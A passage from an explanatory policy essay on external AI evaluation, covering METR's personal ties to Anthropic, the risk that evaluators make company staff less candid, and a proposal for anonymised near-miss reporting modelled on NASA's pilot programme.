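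Personal ties are another problem. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR for its roots in effective altruism and its origins in an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Amodei. The article is hostile and doesn't identify any finding that these ties distorted. Still, people who know enough to evaluate a frontier company have often worked at one, as Benton did, and METR would be wise to keep him away from his old team's work. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence of its independence, though outsiders can't see any criticisms it decided not to make.

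Finally, evaluators could make staff less candid with each other. An engineer who knows that an outsider may read her messages could decide not to write that a test looks badly designed. Managers could also send awkward questions through the company's lawyers, since legally privileged material is off limits to METR. There is no good evidence yet that either has happened, but both would keep signs of problems out of the records evaluators see, so they would understand the company less well.

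Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. AI evaluators could likewise publish what a model did and which safeguard failed without identifying the engineer who made the mistake. Senior managers should have less anonymity, because the public needs to know who saw a warning and chose to go ahead.
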